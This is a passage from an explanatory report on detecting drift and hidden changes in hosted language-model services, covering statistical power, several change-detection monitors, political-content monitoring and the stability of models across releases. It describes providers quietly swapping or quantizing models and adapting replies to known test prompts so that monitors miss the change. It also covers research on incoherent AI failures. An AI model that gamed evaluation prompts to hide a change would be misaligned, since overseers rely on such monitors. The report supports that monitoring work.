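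In January 2026, Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, confirmed on Hacker News that the scaffold had a fault from 26 to 28 January. In the same discussion, a co-author of SWE-bench, the benchmark that supplies such tasks, said that running 50 tasks once a day was not enough and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day.

Testers who underestimate the noise get more false alarms. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the reported standard error is half its true size, a test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time will do so about 33% of the time. One cause of the underestimate is treating related questions as independent. Miller found that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was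 three times the one calculated that way.

### Reusing the same items

Running the same items in both periods removes the noise that comes from one set being harder than the other. Miller's full formula for this case is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_1^2/K_1+\sigma_2^2/K_2\right)}{\delta^2}$$

where $\omega^2$ measures how unevenly the change affects different items, $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the average run-to-run variances on a single item, and $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the numbers of runs per item.

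How much reusing items helps depends on how the model's failures are spread across them. If every item has the same 70% chance of success, reuse does not reduce the number of items needed, because all the noise comes from variation between runs. If the model instead always passes half the items, always fails a tenth, and has a 50% chance on the rest, its average is still 70%. A fault that lowers that 50% to 42.5% brings the average down to 67%, and detecting the fall takes about 1,700 items if they are reused, instead of 3,700.

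With five runs per item in each period, about 350 items would be enough. That is still about 1,700 runs, so here the repeats reduce the number of items to write but not the cost of running them.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test for comparing pass/fail results on the same items. The test uses only the items whose result changed. If a fault makes no difference, about as many items should go from pass to fail as from fail to pass.

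Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour being measured. A monitor at temperature zero could also miss a fault in the code that draws tokens at the settings customers use.

### Testing slices of traffic

An average over all requests dilutes a fault that affects only some of them. If a share $f$ of requests loses $d$ points of accuracy, the overall score falls by only $f \times d$. Detecting the fault from the overall score then takes roughly $1/f^2$ times as many test items as detecting it from the affected requests alone. With $f = 0.8\%$, that is about 15,600 times.

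The calculation with 105,000 items assumed that misrouted requests always failed, but Anthropic said only that the responses to them were worse. If the success rate on those requests fell from 70% to 60%, the average over all requests would fall by 0.08 percentage points, and detecting that would take about five million items per period. A tester who could send items directly to each group of servers would need about 350 per group. If every misrouted request failed, five items sent to the wrong servers would be enough, because a model with a 70% success rate fails five times in a row only 0.24% of the time.

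OpenAI tested parts of its service separately in October 2025, when users complained that its coding agent, Codex, had become worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team ran evaluations on each type of hardware, found that some older machines did slightly worse, and removed them. The team also changed the feedback tool so that engineers could trace a complaint to the machine that had produced the reply. In under 0.25% of sessions, a sampling bug had made the model switch languages mid-answer.

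The team found no single large cause, but it found that Codex performed worse the more often it had summarised its own history within a session, and that a growing share of sessions used this feature. Some users may therefore have seen worse results because their sessions had changed, even with the same model and servers.

Outside testers usually can't choose which servers they get. They can divide their results by time, region, cloud provider or app version, but each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. With 20 slices and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, testers would get an average of one false alarm per round even if nothing were wrong with the service. Lowering the rate to 0.25% per slice brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 5%, but each slice then needs more test items to detect the same change. False alarms also accumulate when automatic change detectors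 check a service every day.

Counting a specific symptom of a fault can take less work than measuring accuracy, because it needs no answer key and can run on ordinary traffic. For example, stray Thai characters almost never appear in English replies from a model that is working properly. If a fault puts them in 0.8% of replies, a check of about 370 replies has a 95% chance of finding at least one affected reply. The check can't detect faults that don't produce this symptom.

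A benchmark cannot detect a fault that none of its items triggers, however many items it has. Benchmark runs normally go straight from one step to the next, so they would not have triggered the bug in idle Claude Code sessions. To find it, testers would have had to leave a session idle for over an hour, resume it, and check several turns later whether the agent could still explain why it had made its earlier edits.

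## Statistical tests for a changed service

A pass rate records each reply only as a 1 or a 0, which is partly why detecting a small fault takes thousands of items. The text of a reply contains much more information. An outside tester can send an endpoint the same short prompts at intervals and test whether the new replies come from the same probability distribution as the old ones. Nobody has to grade the replies, so a prompt can be as simple as a single letter.

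### Comparing an endpoint with public weights

Later monitors build on a test from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024). Many companies sell access to Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public. A provider can save money by quantizing the weights, which means storing them with fewer digits. A tester can check for this by running the original weights and comparing the replies with the provider's.

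Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text, about ten times each. They compared the two sets of replies with MMD, the measure Raj and colleagues used for agents' trajectories. Here, two replies count as similar if they have the same token or character in many of the same positions. In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models that put a hidden statistical watermark in their text.

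In summer 2024, 11 of 31 commercial endpoints failed the test, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that Together did not see the results before publication.)

Closed models such as GPT or Claude have no public weights, so a test must use the endpoint's earlier replies as its baseline.

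### How Stability Monitor compares replies

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe Stability Monitor, which applies this idea continuously. It first collects a baseline "fingerprint" by sending 800 short requests, spread over a fixed set of prompts. It converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar texts get similar numbers. Every few hours it collects a new fingerprint and calculates the energy distance from the baseline for each prompt:

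$$D = 2E|X-Y| - E|X-X'| - E|Y-Y'|$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are random replies from the baseline, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are random replies from the new fingerprint. The first term measures how far the old replies are from the new ones, and the other two subtract the spread within each set. If the two distributions are the same, $D$ is zero apart from sampling noise.

Suppose a model gives Racim's birth year as 1896 in 60% of runs and 1897 in the rest, and the embeddings of the two answers are 1 apart. If the share of 1896 answers changes from $p$ to $q$, then $D = 2(p-q)^2$. A rise from 60% to 80% gives $D = 0.08$.

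Stability Monitor adds up the distances over all prompts and runs a permutation test to see whether the total could be due to chance. It pools the old and new replies to each prompt, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the total. If the service hasn't changed, the real split is no different from a random one. The p-value is the share of random splits with a total at least as large as the real one. If 10 of 1,000 random splits have a total that large, the p-value is 0.01.

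### Why repeated testing needs e-values

False alarms add up over repeated checks, just as they do over slices of traffic. A monitor that tests every six hours runs 20 tests in five days. If the tests are independent and each uses the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

Stability Monitor avoids this by accumulating evidence with e-values. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define an e-value as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing has changed. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, explain the idea in terms of betting. A gambler starts with $1 and bets in every round that the service has changed, multiplying the money by that round's e-value. If nothing has changed, no strategy makes a profit on average, so the gambler rarely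 becomes rich. If $W_t$ is the gambler's money after round $t$, Ville's inequality gives

$$\Pr\left(W_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\ \text{for any } t\right) \le \alpha$$

To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the money reaches $20. This limit holds no matter how often the tester checks or when they stop.

One standard way to convert a p-value into an e-value is $e = 1/(2\sqrt{p})$. A p-value of 0.01 becomes 5, and one of 0.25 becomes 1. Two rounds in a row with a p-value of 0.01 multiply the running product of e-values by 25, which is enough to trigger an alarm, but one such round is not enough. Leshin and colleagues do not specify their conversion or their threshold. After an alarm, the latest fingerprint becomes the new baseline.

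A long quiet period can slow detection. With this conversion, 100 rounds without a change would typically shrink the gambler's dollar to about four billionths of a dollar. If a change then produced a p-value of 0.001 in every round, the alarm would take nine rounds instead of two. As a remedy, *E-detectors* (2022) discusses starting a new test in every round while the earlier ones keep running. This method controls the average time until a false alarm, rather than the chance of ever having one.

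### Does the guarantee hold with one baseline?

Multiplying e-values is valid if they are independent, or if each has an expected value of at most 1 given all earlier rounds, according to *E-values* (2019). Stability Monitor compares every new fingerprint with the same baseline, so neither condition generally holds. If the baseline is unusual by chance, every later fingerprint will look different from it, and the monitor will count that same difference as new evidence in each round.

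The effect can be large. If a single average with normally distributed errors summarises each fingerprint, and the tester uses the conversion above, about 16% of baselines would be far enough from the true average for the product of the e-values to eventually set off a false alarm. The threshold of 20 is supposed to keep this chance below 5%.

Bates, Candès and colleagues found the same problem in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) when they compared many new data points with one reference set. Combining the p-values as if they were independent raised a 5% false-alarm rate to 20.5% when there were three times as many new points as reference points. With still more new points, the rate approached 50%.

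Richter and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing fresh replies from the old model in every round, but a tester can't do that once a hosted model has changed. The tester could instead collect many replies at the start and use each only once. Another option is to average the e-values. *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020) notes that an average is valid under any kind of dependence, but that guarantee covers a single check made at a time chosen in advance, not a check in every round.

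Stability Monitor may still have few false alarms in practice. It found no changes in one live endpoint during November 2025, which would be unlikely if false alarms were very common. But Leshin and colleagues haven't published a long-run false-alarm rate, so the 5% limit is unproven for their system.

### Controlled changes and live providers

To test Stability Monitor, Leshin and colleagues ran a model on their own machine, collected a few hourly fingerprints, and then changed one thing. In separate tests, they replaced a Qwen model with a Llama model, upgraded Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, switched the software that runs the model, and quantized the weights. The monitor detected each change in the next fingerprint.

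The monitor needed 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. A change this small slightly alters how often each reply appears without producing new replies, so each round provides weak evidence. Each test had only a few rounds before the change, so the results don't show how quickly the monitor would detect a change after months without one.

Leshin and colleagues compared live services from companies that host the same model, Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. Only the endpoint run by Moonshot, which created the model, showed no changes in November 2025. At DeepInfra, nearly every fingerprint set off an alarm. A provider that spreads requests over different kinds of hardware can produce a different fingerprint each time, so the alarms don't necessarily mean that DeepInfra kept replacing the model. In December, the monitor flagged a change at another host,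 Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed.

### Tracking log probabilities

Some endpoints return the logarithms of the highest next-token probabilities along with the chosen token. These log probabilities are far more informative than the token itself. If a token's probability rises from 30% to 31%, detecting the change by counting how often the token appears would take about 33,000 replies in each period, but the log probability shows it directly, apart from some noise.

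Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the letter "x" and request a single token in return. The log probabilities still fluctuate, because of the rounding and batch effects that also make results vary at temperature zero. The researchers therefore average each token's log probability over several requests and compare two periods:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

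Here $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the averages for token $i$ in the two periods, and $n$ is the number of tokens. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one additional conversation. It was less sensitive to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute and changes the weights much less. Across all the versions, the chance that an altered model got a higher test statistic than an unaltered one was 0.915, where guessing would give 0.5. Model Equality Testing scored 0.670.

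They also monitored 189 live endpoints every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. To limit false alarms, they counted only changes that were large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average, so they may have missed smaller ones. They had no way to check most of the 37. Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

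None of the suspected changes came from the 19 OpenAI endpoints, but OpenAI's label for its serving setup, a field called system_fingerprint, changes much more often. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent a fixed prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names over two months. Even the name with the fewest labels, a dated snapshot of GPT-4o, returned 37 different ones. The two studies cover different months, but together they suggest that the label often changes when the model's behaviour does not. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated.

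### Prompts with nearly tied tokens

Most endpoints don't return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called B3IT that needs only the text of the replies. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two possible next tokens are almost exactly tied.

If the first token's raw score is ahead of the second's by $\Delta$, and no other token is close, the probability of drawing the first is

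$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

When a model is choosing between two tokens with equal logits, each has a 50% probability at any temperature above zero. If an update puts the first token's logit ahead by 0.01, its probability at a temperature of 1 rises only to 50.25%, which is almost impossible to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so the second token almost never appears. If one token had been well ahead before the update, the same change would have made no visible difference at low temperature.

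To find border inputs, the researchers send random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that get different replies. They sample up to five of these prompts 50 times each as a baseline, then send each one only three times in every later round. A prompt with two equally likely replies will give the same token all three times in a quarter of rounds, but the chance of this happening on all five prompts in the same round is about 0.1%.

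In tests on nine small models, B3IT scored 0.87 at detecting a single step of fine-tuning, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. The researchers also searched for border inputs on 131 inexpensive live endpoints and found at least one on 73% to 78% of them, depending on how hard they searched.

They had already monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier set once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public announcement by Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. The researchers counted a change only if it lasted at least four days, so the method as they used it couldn't give a same-day warning.

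### Access, cost and sensitivity

| Method | What the tester needs | Cost of hourly checks for a year | Small changes detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text of replies | $67 to $146 | Quantization |
| Stability Monitor | Text of replies | About $630 (estimate) | Quantization; a 0.1 change in temperature after 18 rounds |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities, available on 23% of endpoints | $0.14 | One step of fine-tuning |
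| B3IT | Text of replies at temperature zero, and border inputs | $2.20 | One step of fine-tuning |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices of $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. The estimate for Stability Monitor also assumes ten input tokens and five output tokens per request. Testing every six hours instead would cost about $105 a year.

Log-probability tracking is the best choice where it is available, but the provider can remove access to log-probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers. B3IT works on more endpoints, but the tester has to find border inputs for each one and may have to find new ones after a change. Stability Monitor uses the same prompts for every model, which makes providers easier to compare.

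### Harmless changes and missed faults

All four methods detect change, but not whether the service got better or worse. Suppose a model gives Racim's correct birth year, 1896, in 60% of runs. The energy distance is 0.08 whether that share later falls to 40% or rises to 80%. Gao and colleagues compared their measure with accuracy on programming problems and found only a moderate relationship ($R^2 = 0.392$). More sensitive methods make this problem worse because they also detect changes that no user would notice.

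Richter and colleagues address this by comparing scores for a behaviour the tester cares about, such as how toxic the replies are. Their test raises an alarm only if the scores change by more than $\epsilon$, the largest change the tester is willing to accept. They fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training. Even for the Llama versions closest to the original, the strictest form of the test detected the change almost 80% of the time. However, the tester again needs a grader and has to decide in advance which behaviours matter.

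Like benchmarks, these tests also miss a harmful change if none of their prompts triggers it. A single reply to "x" can't show whether a model has begun cutting long answers short. Rare faults are hard to detect too. A routing error like Anthropic's in early August 2025, which affected 0.8% of requests for one model, would affect about six of Stability Monitor's 800 requests and, in 89% of rounds, none of B3IT's 15.

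*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Model Equality Testing on companies that resell access to well-known models. It warns that an endpoint that passes the test may not be genuine, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample. Comparing a reseller with its own past is even less useful because, as *KBF* (2026) points out, resellers change their suppliers and settings so often that a monitor would detect changes constantly.

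A provider that knows the test prompts can also keep its replies to them the same. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest using some public prompts, so that others can repeat the test, and some private ones that change over time. If the replies change only on the private prompts, the provider may have adapted to the public ones. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that no set of prompts can prove a model's identity to a tester who suspects deception. Proof would require special hardware at the provider that signs each reply together with a record of the model and settings that produced it.

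### A proposal for public monitoring

In August 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, published *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026), which proposes standing public monitoring of what AI models tell people about politics. Metaxa and Engler argue that one-off audits aren't enough because models change often and nobody can go back and ask last year's model a new question. They want researchers to put the same questions to many models every day or week and keep the answers.

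Metaxa had already helped to build a smaller version called AI Watchman, described in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025). It asks models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics and records which pages they refuse to repeat. Each round takes about ten days. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on one group of pages about Israel rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from 0% to 20%, but this involved only two pages. OpenAI had not announced either change.

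AI Watchman sends each page only once per round, so a change in a few refusals may be due to chance. When the researchers ran a page called "Anti-abortion movements" 100 times on GPT-4.1, the model refused 75 times, although it had not refused the page in earlier rounds. A single run would have missed this tendency a quarter of the time. Metaxa and Engler now recommend 15 to 25 runs per prompt. Even with 20 runs, the margin of error for a single prompt is about 20 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a change from answering to refusing but too large to detect a slight shift.

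They name cost as the most immediate obstacle but don't give a total. AI Watchman's median page has about 19,000 characters, or roughly 4,750 tokens, which the model has to read and then write out. At the prices used above, running every page once through one model would cost about $220. Twenty runs per page every week would cost about $230,000 a year, and doing the same for ten models in five languages would cost over $11 million a year.

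Short questions would be far cheaper. Asking 1,000 political questions 20 times a week, with answers of about 400 tokens, would cost roughly $5,000 a year per model and language, or about $260,000 for ten models in five languages. These estimates leave out staff, web searches and any hidden reasoning that the provider charges for.

Metaxa and Engler want AI companies to offer researchers cheaper access, and they want foundations and universities to share the monitoring infrastructure. They also call for the US government to fund research and for researchers to have legal protection, since some social media companies have taken researchers to court.

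Cheap change detectors could save money by showing when to run a full round of tests, a use suggested in the paper that introduced log-probability tracking. Researchers would still need regular full rounds, because they have to know how the model answered before the change. A detector that checks the model's reply to "x" would also miss a separate filter that blocks certain political topics, because the filter wouldn't change that reply.

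## Whether larger and newer models are more stable

A developer's newest model is often also its largest, so comparing it with last year's doesn't show whether a difference in stability comes from size or from other changes in the new release. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 can be compared at the same size, because both come in a version with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested models on ten slightly different versions of each instruction. Llama 3.1 followed all ten in 57.1% of cases and Llama 3.3 in 71.0%. Since the two models are the same size, the gain must come from training.

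### Fewer refusals, more wrong answers

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, Nature, 2024) is an influential warning about scaling. The researchers tested 32 models from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM project on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and text editing. They phrased each task in 15 ways and sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant replies were refusals, evasions and text that didn't answer the question.

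Larger models, and models trained to follow instructions, answered more questions correctly. They also avoided far fewer questions, and gave wrong answers to many that earlier models had avoided. Suppose an old model gets 30 of 100 questions right, avoids 60 and gets 10 wrong, while a new model gets 60 right, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. The new model gives twice as many right answers, but also three and a half times as many wrong ones. Among the questions each model doesn't get right, the share it answers wrongly instead of avoiding rises from 14% to 88%.

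Zhou and colleagues found almost no range of questions easy enough that people could trust the models' answers without checking them. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and it came close to perfect on the easier ones only in science. Human checkers didn't make up for these errors, because they often accepted wrong answers as correct.

In the paper's title, "less reliable" refers to errors that users can't predict or spot. But stability under rewording improved with model size and training, although some questions stayed sensitive to their phrasing.

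These results are now mainly of historical interest because the newest model in the study was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and the study left out reasoning models and models with tools. Zhou and colleagues later collected examples of the same faults in o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, but these examples can't show how common the faults were. Refusals also haven't kept disappearing. Under Epoch AI's original prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer most SimpleQA Verified questions.

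### Size and reasoning in later models

Larger models tend to cope better with rewording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and the larger ones were both more accurate and more consistent across paraphrases. But Qwen3-14B was more reliable than Qwen3-32B on the instruction-following test. The Princeton study found that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones when agents repeat an identical task. Larger models can, however, carry out more steps before they fail.

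Even GPT-5, the most reliable model on the instruction-following test, scored 18.3% lower in relative terms when it had to follow all ten versions of an instruction. A small error rate is enough to produce a drop of about this size. A model with an independent 98% chance of following each version would lose about 17%.

The effect of reasoning depends on the type of question. Reasoning made the Qwen3 models more consistent on questions with a correct answer, though many answers still changed with the wording. *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs* (2025) asked models for opinions five times each. Larger models gave steadier opinions, but reasoning made opinions less steady. One likely reason is that different ways of doing a calculation lead to the same result, while different arguments about lifestyle or politics can lead to different opinions.

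Less stable answers can be preferable, because a user who asks twice is more likely to notice an error if the answers differ. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models a graduate economics exam and inserted a misleading passage into some questions. The passage made 37 of the models less accurate. Models without a reasoning mode repeated the same wrong answer more consistently, while the answers of reasoning models varied slightly more.

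A new version can also be much less stable than the model it was built from. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked models 175 clear questions, 20 times each, and had another model sort the replies into incompatible positions. Chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic held a single position in all 20 replies on 71% to 94% of the questions. Versions of GPT-4.1 that the researchers fine-tuned on narrow data did worse. When asked who it was, the original GPT-4.1 gave compatible answers every time, but a version trained on insecure code gave five incompatible answers. Mixing in ordinary training data restored stability in versions trained on politically slanted economics answers.

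### Bias and variance

Statisticians divide error into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which changes from run to run. For a multiple-choice question, write each reply as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other. If $f$ is a reply, $\bar f$ the average reply and $y$ the correct one, then

$$E\|y-f\|^2 = \|y-\bar f\|^2 + E\|f-\bar f\|^2$$

The left side is the total error, and the two terms on the right are the squared bias and the variance. Suppose the correct answer is A and three models each answer ten times:

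| Replies | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance's share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| A six times, B four times | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |
| A nine times, B once | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

In the second row, the average reply is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so the squared bias is $(1-0.6)^2+(0-0.4)^2=0.32$. A majority vote over many runs would correct the answers of the second and third models but never those of the first.

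### "The Hot Mess of AI"

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this split to study how advanced AI systems are likely to fail. An AI that consistently pursued the wrong goal would show high bias, while one that failed differently each time would show high variance. Failures of the second kind would look more like industrial accidents. The researchers call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". They measured it for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question.

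Variance made up a larger share of error on questions that took more reasoning and on programming tasks that took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared runs of the same question. Runs with more reasoning than the median for that question had a higher variance share than shorter runs, although accuracy was about the same. By contrast, setting a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered the share for most models. Averaging several answers also lowered it, but an agent often can't do this because its actions may be irreversible.

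The results for model size were mixed. In larger Qwen3 models, variance made up a smaller share of the error on easy questions but a similar or larger share on the hardest, though the increase was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface, and found that bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew. They took this to suggest that models learn the right target before they learn to pursue it reliably.

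Part of the size result may come from the formula. Between the second and third rows of the table, bias and variance both fall, but variance's share of the error rises from 60% to 90%. If a model's wrong answers to a question are all the same, this share exactly equals its accuracy on that question. A model that improves on a hard question can therefore seem more "incoherent" because it is right more often.

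The study's main figures use logarithms instead of squares, which makes the problem worse for models that reply with a single letter. Graham and colleagues point out that this version counts essentially all error as variance whenever the most common answer is correct. They also found that most conventional measures of inconsistency fell as models got larger on the study's own data.

Critics on the forum LessWrong also objected to the presentation. In *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, RobertM argued that the abstract emphasizes exceptions. On four of five groups of questions, for example, the share of error due to variance fell as Google's Gemma 3 models got larger. RobertM added that a model with almost no error could still count as highly incoherent, so the measure is little evidence of whether a model could pursue a harmful goal.

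The researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. Their revised summary describes an "inconsistent relationship" between a model's intelligence and the incoherence of its errors. But they maintain that the share is informative because, as developers work to reduce total error, it helps to know what the remaining failures will look like.

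The result for reasoning length is stronger than the one for size because runs of the same question differed in variance even though their accuracy was similar. The cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the available answers than a short one. If so, the pattern comes from the questions rather than from the models becoming less coherent as they reason.

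### Safety scores across three generations

A separate problem is whether a score for one release still holds for the next. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, tested it on four lines of open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma), with three generations of each. They used five benchmarks of truthfulness, social bias and safety, with the same 200 items per benchmark for every model and three prompt templates. If $s_g$ is a model's average score over the templates and $s_{g'}$ is its successor's, both as fractions between 0 and 1, the score drift rate is

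$$\text{SDR} = 100\,(s_{g'}-s_g)$$

Four model lines, each with two transitions between generations, give 40 score changes across five benchmarks. Ignoring sign, the average change was 8.00 percentage points. Chance alone produced an average of 2.22 points in a simulation where successive generations had the same underlying success rate. Scores fell in 19 of the 40 cases, so newer models were not reliably better. Growth in model size doesn't explain the drift, because the average change was still 7.68 points where both generations had the same number of parameters.

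The size of the change varied widely between model lines. The mean change, calculated from the published scores, was 11.3 points for Qwen and 3.7 for Mistral. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, Qwen's score rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%, while Mistral's stayed between 50% and 51.2%.

The simulation treats the three templates as independent tests, although they use the same items. If their results were perfectly correlated, the noise would be $\sqrt3$ times as large, or about 3.8 points. That is still less than half the observed average, but it would be enough to account for the changes in the Mistral line. Fan and colleagues didn't keep the results for individual items, so nobody can check how correlated they were. (Reusing the items across generations has the opposite effect and reduces noise.)

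It is less clear that the scores measure trustworthiness. Four of the five benchmarks were non-standard versions, and two of those used labels generated by a simple rule. On CrowS-Pairs, which the researchers turned into a forced choice between two sentences, all 12 models scored between 49.5% and 58.3%, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. Replies were also limited to 64 tokens, even with the template for step-by-step reasoning, so a newer model that wrote longer explanations could lose points because it was cut off before its answer.

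The study is good evidence that scores on a fixed test can change a lot between releases. But it used small models, with at most 12 billion parameters, and ran them with compressed weights, so it is weak evidence about how much safer or more dangerous each release became.

### Political answers at three providers

*Changing Tunes* (2026) followed commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for 36 weeks. Each week, the researchers asked the same 200 questions on 12 political topics, based on real changes in regulation. The answers generally stayed neutral, but they became more hedged and moved slightly to the right, more so for some topics and models. The shifts often coincided with new model versions.

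That timing suggests that the developers' updates caused the shift, but doesn't show that anyone intended it. A new version may also have newer training data, and the policies themselves may have changed in the meantime. A rightward shift also doesn't show whether the earlier or later answers were fairer.

Daily measurements show more clearly when answers change. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots rate presidential actions in the weeks before the US midterm elections. For most models, ratings 25 days apart differed only 0.06 to 0.14 points more than ratings one day apart. For Mistral, the difference grew from 0.67 to about 1.0, mostly because of a single change to its system. Comparing only the first and last days could make such a jump look like a gradual trend.

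Even-handedness also goes up and down between releases, so one model's score may not hold for the next. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scored how similarly models respond to matched requests from opposing political sides, in both tone and helpfulness. GPT-5 averaged 64.7%, GPT-5.2 43.0% and GPT-5.5 57.2%.

### Carrying a score to the next release

Current commercial models can change even more than the small open ones did. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 82% of the main sample as worth accepting, while Opus 5.5 rated only 12% as worth accepting. Among human reviews, 31% favoured acceptance. When Guo ran each of these two versions again, only one paper changed between acceptance and rejection. Both versions were stable, but a conference that switched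 from one to the other would have got very different decisions.

The update changed the model's verdicts more than its rankings. On another 57 papers, the two versions' estimates of where each paper ranked had a correlation of 0.73, although the shares they would accept differed by 44 percentage points. An old ranking may still be useful after an update, but a pass mark set for one version may not work for the next. Even when Guo told both models that about 30% of papers were accepted, Opus 4.6 rated 92% as worth accepting and Opus 5.5 still rated 12%.

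Similarly, if a company requires a safety score of at least 60%, a model that scored 65% may have a successor that fails, because a typical change in the study by Fan and colleagues was more than 5 points. A wider margin is not a good substitute for testing the successor, because the largest fall in the study was 26.6 points.

Fan and colleagues recommend recording the exact model version and test date with every score. They would repeat the tests after any change to the weights, size, training recipe, chat format or how the model splits text into tokens, rather than on a fixed schedule. A republished copy with identical weights wouldn't need a new test. Customers of hosted models often can't see such changes, so they need regular retests or a change detector.

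## When the questions and the facts change

A model whose weights, settings and servers all stay the same can still do better or worse over time, because people bring it different questions and because the correct answers change. If questions of type $k$ make up a share $w_{k,t}$ of what users ask in period $t$, and the model gets a share $a_{k,t}$ of them right, its overall accuracy is

$$S_t = \sum_k w_{k,t}\,a_{k,t}$$

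New topics and new users change the shares $w$, while new facts change the accuracies $a$. Suppose a model answers 90% of cooking questions and 60% of tax questions correctly. If tax questions grow from 20% to 50% of all questions, the model's overall accuracy falls from 84% to 75%. If a new tax law then cuts its accuracy on tax questions to 40%, overall accuracy falls to 65%. A change detector would find nothing in either case, because the model still replies to each prompt as it did before.

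### Models trained on a single year of text

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, looked for this kind of shift in three large collections of web text that developers use for training, with pages dating from 2013 to 2025. Documents grew longer and easier to compress, and the mix of topics moved steadily away from that of 2013. Some of the change comes from the archive behind these collections, which widened its coverage in 2017, and the number of websites at least doubled that year. AI-written text also became more common after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but the other trends had started long before.

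To find out whether this matters to a model, the researchers trained a separate small one, with 411 million parameters, on each year of each collection and tested it on every year. Some years are harder to predict than others, so they compared each model with the one trained on the test year itself. If $L(s,t)$ is the prediction error on text from year $t$ of a model trained on year $s$, the excess error is

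$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t)$$

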